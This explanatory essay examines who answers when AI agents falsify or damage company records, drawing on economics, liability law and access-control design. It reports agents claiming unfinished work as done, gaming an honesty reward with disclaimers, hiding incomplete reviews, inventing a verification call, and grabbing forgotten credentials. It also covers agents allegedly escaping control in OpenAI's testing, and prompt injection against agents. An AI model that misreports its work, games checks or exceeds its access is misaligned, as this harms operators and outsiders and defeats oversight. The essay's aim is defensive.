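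Models differ widely in how often they reach an answer without doing the work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured this across 97 tasks. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet did it in roughly one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did it in half. In most of these cases, the agent gave the expected value even though that value appeared in nothing it had run or read. The researchers checked every such finding for Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and confirmed them all. The gap between models suggests that providers' choices affect the rate, but it doesn't show which choices.

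Rewarding agents for honesty also requires a way to measure it, and agents can learn to exploit that measure. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. In company records, a warning on every ledger entry would not help a clerk find the wrong one.

### Where the comparison with an employee fails

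A clerk who pads a report usually wants to save effort, earn a bonus or avoid blame, and an employment contract can use those motives to discourage padding. Holmström's 1979 model of such contracts depends on the delegate disliking both effort and risk. An AI agent earns no wage, so a company cannot influence it with fines or bonuses.

Threats in an agent's instructions can have effects the operator doesn't want. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents under neutral instructions with agents under instructions that induced deception. In one coding task, the inducing instructions pressed for quick delivery and warned that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring a penalty. Deception rates were higher under the inducing instructions in all three types of task. Those instructions were blunter than most managers would write, and some explicitly urged the agent to report success. Still, if a wholesaler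 tells its agent that every invoice *must* be cleared by five o'clock, the agent may falsely report more invoices as cleared without clearing more of them.

The operator also has little control over what its agent learned to do. An employer can change a clerk's bonus if it encourages bad behavior, but a wholesaler that rents a model cannot change the scores used to train it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent inherits goals from several sources and that some of these goals contradict each other. The user's instructions are only one of those sources. Bad behavior can also spread much further than it would among staff, because thousands of companies may be running the same model.

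What the theory says about information and limits applies to AI agents better than what it says about pay. A second signal still helps the wholesaler decide how much to trust its agent. Holmström and Milgrom found that constraints can substitute for incentives, and that employers use them heavily where performance is hard to assess. If an agent cannot respond to pay, the company has to rely mainly on limiting its access.

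Adding agents does not remove the need for those limits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists delegation to subagents among the enduring problems of agency, alongside information asymmetry, authority and loyalty. Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents. The agents opened more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

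### Broad access when others bear the loss

Incentive theory applies more directly to the company than to its AI agent, because a company responds to money. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes moral hazard as a delegate taking more risk than the principal wants because the delegate does not bear the full consequences. A company that gives an agent broad access keeps all of the convenience, but its customers and suppliers may bear part of any loss the agent causes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that companies are connecting agents to customer databases, code repositories and financial software.

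Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad access is worth $200,000 a year to a company and carries a 5 percent chance of a $2 million loss. Narrow access is worth $150,000, because staff have to step in more often, and carries a 1 percent chance of the same loss. The expected loss is $100,000 with broad access and $20,000 with narrow access. Narrow access is therefore better when everyone's losses are counted, because it is worth $130,000 after subtracting the expected loss, compared with $100,000 for broad access.

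The company counts only its own share of the losses. If that share is s, it nets $200,000 − ($100,000 × s) from broad access and $150,000 − ($20,000 × s) from narrow access. The two are equal when s is 0.625.

| Share of losses the company bears | Broad access nets it | Narrow access nets it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $160,000 | $142,000 |
| 62.5% | $137,500 | $137,500 |
| 80% | $120,000 | $134,000 |
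| 100% | $100,000 | $130,000 |

A company that bears 40 percent of losses will choose broad access, which leaves all parties combined $30,000 a year worse off. It will choose narrow access only if it bears more than 62.5 percent. The share a company bears depends on contracts, on who holds the money when it disappears, and on legal liability.

Undetected falsification lowers the share of losses that the company expects to pay. Suppose it would have to pay 80 percent of any detected loss, which is enough to make it choose narrow access. If falsified records hide half of the losses, and the hidden ones fall entirely on other people, its expected share drops to 40 percent and broad access becomes the better choice for the company. With these numbers, at least 78 percent of losses must be detected for the company to choose narrow access.

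Broad access may itself make losses harder to detect, for instance by letting the agent edit its own log. If half the losses go undetected under broad access but all are detected under narrow access, the company nets $160,000 with broad access and $134,000 with narrow. Its gain from choosing broad access, the worse option overall, then grows from $18,000 to $26,000.

This argument applies only to losses that fall on somebody else. If the agent pays a fake supplier with the wholesaler's own money, the wholesaler bears the loss whether or not it notices. But it may still choose badly because it does not know the true risk. A company that bears every loss but notices only half of them would estimate the risk at 2.5 percent for broad access and 0.5 percent for narrow access. Broad access would then seem to net $150,000 and narrow access $140,000, when the true figures are $100,000 and $130,000.

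### Providers' default settings

Providers face a similar trade-off. A product that starts with broad permissions completes more tasks in a customer's first week and interrupts people less often. The customer can easily see both benefits when deciding whether to pay. The extra risk is harder to see, and if an agent deletes a database, the customer is likely to bear most of the loss. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the provider is rewarded much more for the measured task, completing work with few interruptions, than for the unmeasured one, limiting risk.

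Railway's defaults in the PocketOS case fit this reasoning, since its narrower tokens were easy to overlook and deletions by software took effect at once. But Railway may not have weighed its sales against its customers' safety, because a convention like immediate deletion can last for years when nobody has a strong reason to change it.

Some providers choose caution over convenience. Claude Code, for example, asks a person for approval by default, which makes it slower to use. A cautious default can still fail if it interrupts people so often that they turn it off, and the provider can then accurately say that the customer chose the risk.

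### Reasons not to look for failures

A company may be better off not knowing what its agent has done. In the example where half of the losses stay hidden, the company nets $160,000 with broad access. A free audit that found every loss would cut that to $120,000, or to $134,000 if the company then narrowed the access. A company that considered only its own profit would therefore turn the audit down. A real audit also costs money, takes staff time, and may produce a document that a customer's lawyer later asks to see.

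Companies also have good reasons to look for problems caused by agents, since early discovery can limit the damage, and a company whose own money is at risk wants to know where it went. Even organizations with strong reasons to look can miss these problems for a long time. TechTarget reports that one of the three intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for months.

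The evidence on whether providers hide failures is mixed. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect. He suggests that commercial incentives to understate problems might be part of the reason, but also points to his unusual tasks and Anthropic's reliance on its own metrics. Smyth and colleagues, however, note that Anthropic's published safety reports now score false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among its models' misbehaviors. OpenAI also published its embarrassing October cases, although laboratories have disclosed some other incidents late.

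Providers that look for failures and publish them are easier to criticize than providers that do neither. In November 2026, Redwood Research faulted OpenAI for a lack of transparency about which monitoring cases reach human review. The complaint may be fair, but outsiders could make it in such detail only because OpenAI had disclosed the problem. If customers punish providers more for disclosing failures than for staying silent, providers will disclose less.

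### Reputation, customers and insurance

Companies may take care without outside pressure because they want to protect their reputations. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that the eventual cost of falsified records can far exceed the profit from them. In the access example, the company bears 40 percent of a $2 million loss. If it also expected to lose $1 million of future business, its total loss would equal 90 percent of the $2 million, and it would choose narrow access. But customers can react only to problems they learn about. The managers at Wells Fargo presumably knew that a scandal would hurt the bank, but some opened the accounts anyway because the daily sales figures affected them sooner.

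Customers can also demand care in advance. Economists call credentials, warranties and performance histories "signals" when they help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. A provider's promise to cover losses from its default settings would be a signal, because the promise is expensive for a provider whose defaults are dangerous. A small rental firm cannot negotiate such a promise, but a large bank might be able to.

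In the previous two years, Railway and Replit each announced new safeguards after public complaints by Crane and Lemkin. Both complaints concerned deletions that the customers noticed quickly. A customer whose ledger contains a plausible false entry may not know to complain until much later, so these cases are weak evidence of whether complaints would also reduce falsification.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the model behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, because it makes the products less useful. He was more skeptical that commercial incentives alone would fix the versions that are hard to notice and measure.

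Insurance can encourage care or weaken it. Suppose the company in the access example is liable for every loss and buys a policy that covers them all at the same price whatever the agent can reach. It will choose broad access, which is worth $200,000 to it, over narrower access, which is worth $150,000. Holmström and Milgrom mention the same problem with home insurance, where insured owners have too little reason to invest in fire prevention.

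One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder still pays. Holmström's 1979 paper shows that the best accident insurance includes a deductible when the insurer cannot see the policyholder's precautions. In this example, however, the company would prefer narrow access only if the deductible exceeded $1.25 million of the $2 million loss, and few companies would want such a policy.

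The insurer could do better by basing the premium on the agent's access. If it charged the expected loss, $100,000 for broad access and $20,000 for narrow, the company would net $100,000 with broad access and $130,000 with narrow, so it would choose narrow. This argument is theoretical and depends on the insurer being able to check the agent's access. The premium would also leave out losses to customers who have no claim against the company. To price the wholesaler's policy, the insurer would need to know which credentials the accounts agent holds, and it should check this with the bank and in the accounting system rather than rely on the agent's log.

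## Who answers for what an agent changes

The share of a loss that a company expects to bear depends partly on whether anyone can make it answer for its agent. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a manager, an auditor or a court, when the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a frank account of an incident is not accountable for it unless someone can also question the account and act on the answer.

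An AI agent can explain what it did, but a court cannot fine it and a manager cannot dismiss it in any way that matters to it. A person or a company therefore has to answer for what it does. Nian and colleagues' definition, which centers on what an auditor can establish, covers only the evidence that a court or other body needs before it can judge anyone.

Accountability is easy to confuse with causation, traceability and legal liability. Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler's accounts agent and asks it to change the packaging supplier's bank account. The agent changes the account in the ledger and adds the note "confirmed with supplier by telephone", although nobody made a call. The clerk reads the note and approves the payment, and $8,400 goes to the fraudster. The email, the invented note, the agent's access to bank details and the clerk's approval all caused the loss. Traceability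 is the ability to follow the payment back to those causes. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to compensate somebody or pay a penalty.

Even if the wholesaler traces every step, it might find that nobody owes it the money. It might also owe the supplier $8,400 without ever learning why the agent invented the call. The clerk may have to explain the approval to a manager without being liable to anyone outside the company.

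### One false entry, four explanations

When the supplier complains, the clerk can say that the payment file recorded a telephone check, and that the wholesaler introduced the agent so that clerks would stop making those calls. The wholesaler, as the operator, can say that it bought a product advertised for accounts work, and that no sensible buyer expects such a product to invent a phone call. The harness maker can reply that its software only carried out the tool calls it received, and that the wholesaler chose to let the agent edit bank details. The model's provider can point to its warnings that models make mistakes, and add that the harness maker could have required proof of a call before accepting the change.

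All four may be telling the truth. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government decisions that involve so many officials that no single one seems responsible for the result. AI agents make the problem worse in one respect, because no person took the step that would normally attract the most blame, recording a call that never took place.

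The supplier can largely ignore the dispute. It delivered the packaging, and paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt, so it can sue the wholesaler on the contract and needs to prove only the delivery, the price and the missing payment. The dispute matters more to people without such a contract, and to the wholesaler when it tries to recover the money from someone else.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss that the law compensates. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's general rule is that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

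There is still no settled standard of ordinary care for a company with an AI agent. One well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. In the earlier example, narrowing the agent's access prevents $80,000 a year in expected losses at a cost of $50,000 in lost convenience, so the company is negligent under Hand's test if it leaves the access broad. Courts rarely have such figures, and they look more at what similar companies do and what warnings the defendant had received.

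The claimant's main difficulty is getting evidence. To show that the wholesaler gave its agent too much access, the claimant needs to know which credentials the agent held on the day, and only the wholesaler and its software suppliers know that. A lawsuit can force them to disclose it, but few people would sue over $8,400.

Many courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship. Suppose the agent marks a customer's paid bill as unpaid, a credit agency repeats the error, and a landlord relying on its report turns away a good tenant. The landlord loses rent but would probably recover nothing from the wholesaler, even with clear proof of carelessness. An important exception covers people who reasonably rely on a false statement carelessly made to them.

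### Acting through a chatbot

That exception decided the best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its AI system told a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) concerned a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told him he could not. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

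According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to establish that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement through the chatbot was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

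The same reasoning could apply to the accounts agent. If it tells the packaging supplier that an overdue bill "was paid on Tuesday", and the supplier ships another load because of this, the wholesaler would struggle to argue that the statement was not its own. But the ruling carries little weight as precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem only superficially. The chatbot also only gave advice, so the tribunal did not have to consider an agent that had changed the airline's records, or several companies blaming one another for the change.

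Claimants have a simpler route when the wrong is committed by human staff, because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The claimant has to prove that the person was an employee, that they committed a wrong, and that the wrong was connected with their job. If the clerk carelessly approved the $8,400 payment, the wholesaler is liable.

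This rule is hard to apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. A claimant may therefore have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the program, which is harder than showing that a clerk was careless. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes that courts compare what the AI did with an objective standard of conduct, without asking what it intended. If a careful bookkeeper would not have recorded a call that was never made, the company would be liable for the false record. This seems the better rule for company records, because otherwise a company could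 reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an agent that makes the same mistakes.

### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person sue the manufacturer directly. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can be a design that makes every copy of the product too dangerous, or a failure to warn users of a danger they could have avoided.

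American lawyers are now trying both theories against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads negligence and strict liability for design defect and failure to warn. Florida's attorney general combined negligence, strict liability and public nuisance in a suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These are allegations, and the strict liability claims would be of limited help to a company with a damaged ledger, because most American states do not allow such claims for purely financial loss and leave it to contract law.

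The European Union has replaced its old product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

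The wholesaler cannot rely on these presumptions, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data is not used for professional purposes. If a storage company's agent deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer may have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. The directive does not cover a ledger, a supplier file or a rental firm's booking database. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims for harm from AI, so a European company whose agent ruins its records still depends on its contracts and on national law.

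### Contract terms

Software contracts commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profit, and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the wholesaler pays $1,000 a month for its agent, such a cap limits its claim to $12,000, or 0.6 percent of a $2 million loss. To recover more, the wholesaler would have to prove that the provider broke the contract and that the cap is unenforceable. California, for example, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury, but an agent's mistake would seldom be either.

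A cap binds only the parties to the contract. The packaging supplier never agreed to it and can claim the full debt from the wholesaler, which can then recover at most $12,000 from the provider. Companies in the wholesaler's position can therefore bear most of the loss themselves.

A company that wants to rely on its terms also has to produce them. In an email to a mailing list for legal scholars, Low quotes the Moffatt tribunal's finding that Air Canada "has not proven a contractual defence" and asks what conditions the airline could have had in mind.

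### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not answer any of these claims by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assembly Bill 316, which added the section, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

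The law firm Baker Botts accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The provision creates no new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the $8,400 example, the wholesaler cannot defend itself by blaming the agent, which could never pay. It can still blame the harness maker, which can in turn blame the provider. AB 316 does not determine which of these companies is liable.

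Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. An operator cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen an accounts agent inventing a phone call. Both arguments describe the same event, so courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability merely restates the forbidden defense. Arguing that the event was unforeseeable is also getting harder, because Smyth and colleagues' measurements of false claims about completed work and OpenAI's reports on its own agents are public. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask why the operator did not take them into account.

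### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the first case a state has brought over cyberattacks by AI agents. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In another alleged incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

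The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tests its models. It also claims that the testing created a public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state would have to show that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct, but not that any particular victim lost a particular sum. It therefore avoids much of the proof that a private claimant would need.

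According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (YAC News, 2026) reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the 80-plus cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as separate cyberattacks. The gap between the two figures would still matter if the state can prove it, because a company that discloses only a third of its incidents gives outsiders a misleading record even if every disclosure is accurate.

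OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, and he described the company's response since July as extensive and transparent. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports the company's answer that it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

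*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier description of the attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That may be accurate, but it does little to settle who is responsible. OpenAI developed the models, built the test environment and ran the agents, so it has no separate operator or harness maker to blame. That makes the case simpler than most disputes over company records will be, and the wholesaler could not learn from a ruling against OpenAI how a court would divide the blame among four parties.

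The penalties alone would matter little to OpenAI. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 incidents, counted as one violation each, would cost the two companies a total of $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests, and either order could cost far more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, since each side can demand documents from the other. In Bovens's terms, the court would give the public a forum that can demand answers, unless the parties settle first.

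### Operator error or defective product

When an agent damages a company's records, the provider has an interest in blaming operator error, and the operator has an interest in blaming a defect in the product. Crane and Railway argued along these lines about the token in the PocketOS case. Both can be right, because an operator can misuse a product whose design makes misuse likely. Product law generally expects manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, so a provider does not avoid responsibility merely by showing that a careful customer would have chosen a safer setting.

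It is more useful to ask which party could have prevented the loss most cheaply, an approach the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For the $8,400 payment, the answer is different for each thing that might have gone wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential allowed it to edit bank details, though it only needed to enter invoices | The wholesaler | The accounting system's permission settings on that day |
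| The harness made the change without waiting for an approval that the wholesaler had switched on | The harness maker | The harness's version and settings, and the time of the approval |
| The model noted a telephone call that nobody made | The provider, if its model does this often | The model's input and output, and the telephone bill |
| The clerk approved the payment despite a visible warning | The wholesaler, through training and staffing | What the screen showed the clerk |

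Several of these can apply at once, and a court may then divide the loss. The division depends heavily on evidence, and the parties do not have equal access to it. The wholesaler can look up its own permission settings, but only the provider knows how often the same model has invented such notes for other customers. This gives the provider a large advantage if it blames operator error. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

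Calling an incident "operator error" also affects what gets fixed. If everyone accepts that the clerk made a mistake, the wholesaler will retrain the clerk and the provider will change nothing, although a hundred other customers may be running the same model with the same default settings. An operator should therefore be slow to accept the label as a complete explanation, even when it is partly true.

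### A named owner, strict liability or shared liability

One proposal is to give every agent a named human owner who answers for what it does. This is cheap, and it means a supplier or auditor with a complaint knows whom to ask. Banks in the United Kingdom have followed a similar principle since 2016, with named senior managers answerable for particular parts of the business.

The owner may take the blame for an agent's changes without having had any control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An owner who approves several hundred agent actions a day is in this position, as overstretched as the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study. Owners bear a fair amount of responsibility if they can narrow the agent's access or switch it off without asking anyone. But even they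 cannot pay for a $2 million loss, so naming an owner does little to compensate the victims.

Strict operator liability would make the company that runs an agent pay for the harm the agent does to others, however careful the company had been. Its main advantage over negligence is that victims need less evidence. In the access example, suppose victims discover all the losses but can prove that the company was careless in only 40 percent of cases. Under negligence, the company nets $160,000 with broad access and $150,000 with narrow access, since a careful company owes nothing, so it chooses broad access. Under strict liability, it nets $100,000 with broad access and $130,000 with narrow access, so it chooses narrow access.

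Strict liability also discourages uses of agents that do more harm than good even when the operator is careful. If an agent saves its operator $15,000 a year but costs other people an expected $20,000 despite every reasonable precaution, the operator profits from running it under a negligence rule but can expect to lose money under strict liability. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the general point.

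There are two serious objections to making only the operator liable. First, a company with $500,000 in assets can pay at most a quarter of a $2 million loss, so it will act as though it bore only a quarter and give the agent broad access. Insurance can help only if the premium depends on the agent's access. Second, the operator cannot retrain the model or redesign the harness. Suppose a provider could spend $100,000 on a safer default that halves the remaining 1 percent annual risk of such a loss for each of 100 customers. Each customer would save $10,000 a year in expected losses, or $1 million in total. If only the operators are liable, the provider has no direct reason to spend the money, and a single small customer can hardly make it do so.

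Splitting liability in fixed shares can make the operator less careful, even though it seems to answer that objection by giving the provider a stake. If the operator and the provider each bear half of every loss, the operator nets $150,000 with broad access and $140,000 with narrow access. Narrow access becomes the better choice for the operator only if it bears more than 62.5 percent of each loss.

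Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this difficulty is general. When several parties each affect a result and divide all of it among themselves, their shares add up to 100 percent, so they cannot all face the full effect of what they do. They can if each also has to pay someone outside the group. If the operator and the provider each pay half the compensation, and each also pays the state a penalty of the same size, each bears the equivalent of the entire loss. Civil penalties of the kind California is seeking could work this way, though they would have to be far larger than $2,500. They would also give both companies a stronger reason to keep quiet about a false record.

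Dividing the loss by fault avoids the problem of fixed shares, because an operator that grants needless access pays for the resulting damage. But it brings back the problem of evidence, and whoever is owed money has to wait while the companies argue. The fairest arrangement for outsiders is probably to let them claim the whole loss from the operator without proving fault. The operator could then recover from the harness maker or the provider whatever part it can trace to a defect. The operator chose to use the agent, knows who the other companies are, and can insist on records from them before it signs a contract. This works only if the law stops providers from capping that recovery at a year's fees, and small operators would need insurance.

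This arrangement can include a named owner. At the wholesaler, the company would immediately pay the supplier its $8,400, and the head of accounts, as the named owner, would have to explain why an agent deployed to enter invoices could change bank account details.

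## Limiting what an agent may change

A wholesaler can instruct its accounts agent never to change bank details, but the instruction works only if the model follows it. The wholesaler can set a firmer limit by giving the agent a credential that doesn't permit that change. The accounting system will then reject the change even if a fraudster's email leads the model to attempt it.

A limit in software can still fail if the agent can reach the software that enforces it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source agents they tested ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as their processing of incoming text. An attacker who took over the text processing might also be able to tamper with the file controls. The wholesaler's limits are safer in the accounting system or at the bank, where the agent and its harness cannot alter them.

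### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under which every program and user should have only the access the job requires. They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks. The rule therefore suits AI agents, because most of their mistakes involve no attacker.

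The accounts agent needs to read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers, add entries to the supplier ledger and submit payments for approval. It does not need to change bank details, delete entries, open the payroll or edit its own log.

Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every attempt at access. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to agents. They argue that a system should authorize each tool call when the agent makes it, because a broad credential issued at the start cannot reflect what happens later. For example, an agent may read a fraudulent email after receiving the credential and be misled by it.

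A fraudster who has no permission to change anything in a wholesaler's systems may be able to persuade an agent that does. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, and they call the trick prompt injection when the persuasion is hidden in text that the agent reads. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its work requires, limits the damage because the fraudster cannot use the agent to do something it has no permission to do.

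Excess access is common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, add-on packages that describe how an agent should do a type of task, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of them, just under 10 percent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system in which agents worked on customer identity checks. Their tools initially had broad permissions because the access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. This was an audit problem even without any misuse, because the agent could do more than a single case required and the access review contained no reason for the extra access. The wholesaler's auditor could similarly ask why an agent that only enters invoices can change bank details, even if it has never done so.

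Deciding what access an agent needs is harder when nobody can predict what it will do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST paper, raises this as an open question. The problem is small for the accounts agent, since every invoice requires the same few operations, but an agent that repairs servers might need access to almost anything. Its operator can start with narrow access and have a person decide on each request for more, but this takes time, and saving time was probably the reason for using an agent.

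A narrow limit can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at its cybersecurity center, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The agent at PocketOS did roughly that. So a company that narrows an agent's access should also remove old keys from every file the agent can read.

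### Separation of duties and controlled transactions

Least privilege alone would not stop the wholesaler from giving one agent too much power. An agent that handles invoices from arrival to payment arguably needs to enter, approve and pay them. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this kind of problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that a business mostly needs to protect its data from fraud and error, whereas military security is mostly about secrecy, and they borrowed two methods from bookkeeping.

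One way to limit what an agent may change is the well-formed transaction, in which nobody edits the data directly and every change goes through a program that keeps the records consistent. An accounts agent, for example, would have no access to the ledger's database. It would call an "enter invoice" operation that accepts invoices only from suppliers already on the list, rejects duplicate invoice numbers and never overwrites an earlier entry. The accounting system would mark a bill as paid only when the bank confirmed the payment, so the agent could not falsely mark it as paid.

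The other is separation of duties. The agent enters the invoice, the clerk approves the payment, and the bank makes it and keeps its own record. A different employee changes bank details, after calling the supplier on a number already on file. In Clark and Wilson's model, whoever certifies a program that changes the data must not be able to run it. For the wholesaler, this means an agent that uses "enter invoice" should have no access to the code behind it, and a programming agent that maintains that code should have no access to the live ledger.

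At least one of the duties should go to a person or to a simple program that checks fixed rules. Dividing the duties between two AI agents is somewhat safer than giving them all to one, since each agent has fewer permissions. But two agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way, and an email that fools one may well fool the other. Two clerks can also make the same mistake, but they are less alike than two agents running on the same model.

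### A permission for one payment

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on how agents should get permission to act. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards for this purpose. The main one is OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for someone at another service without learning that person's password. The steps for the wholesaler's $8,400 payment might look like this.

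The agent first needs its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically proves its identity. The credential has an expiry date and should be short-lived. They also forbid giving the model access to any credentials. The harness uses them instead, so the model cannot reveal them in response to a deceptive email.

The clerk then signs in to an authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, and approves the payment. The server gives the agent a token, a signed piece of data that represents this permission. The token identifies the agent in one field and the clerk in another. The payment system can check both, and it could refuse a payment that exceeds the clerk's own limit even if the agent is allowed to submit it.

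The permission, or grant, should cover as little as possible. Ordinary OAuth tokens often work for many transactions, and a token for "payments" would let the agent pay anyone any amount. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much finer permissions. The grant for this invoice could name the packaging supplier, its account number, the sum of $8,400 and the invoice number, and it could expire after one use or ten minutes, whichever comes first.

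The payment system compares the agent's payment request with the grant. It rejects the request if the agent asks for $84,000, names a different account, or has already received a payment under the same grant. Large services often pass a request through several internal programs, any of which might leak the token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that such a service exchange the token for a transaction token, which works only for that transaction and becomes useless if someone alters the amount.

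The clerk may also need to withdraw the grant, perhaps because the supplier calls to say it sent the invoice by mistake. The authorization server would then notify the payment system, which must stop honoring the grant without undue delay, even if it has saved an earlier decision to allow the payment. Revocation cannot recover money that has already left the bank. If the notice gets lost, the grant's short lifetime still limits any misuse by the agent to ten minutes.

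These checks establish that the clerk approved a payment to this account, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. If the fraudster's account number is already in the supplier file, the grant will contain it and the payment will pass every check. The wholesaler therefore has to protect the bank details separately, with a different credential and a different person.

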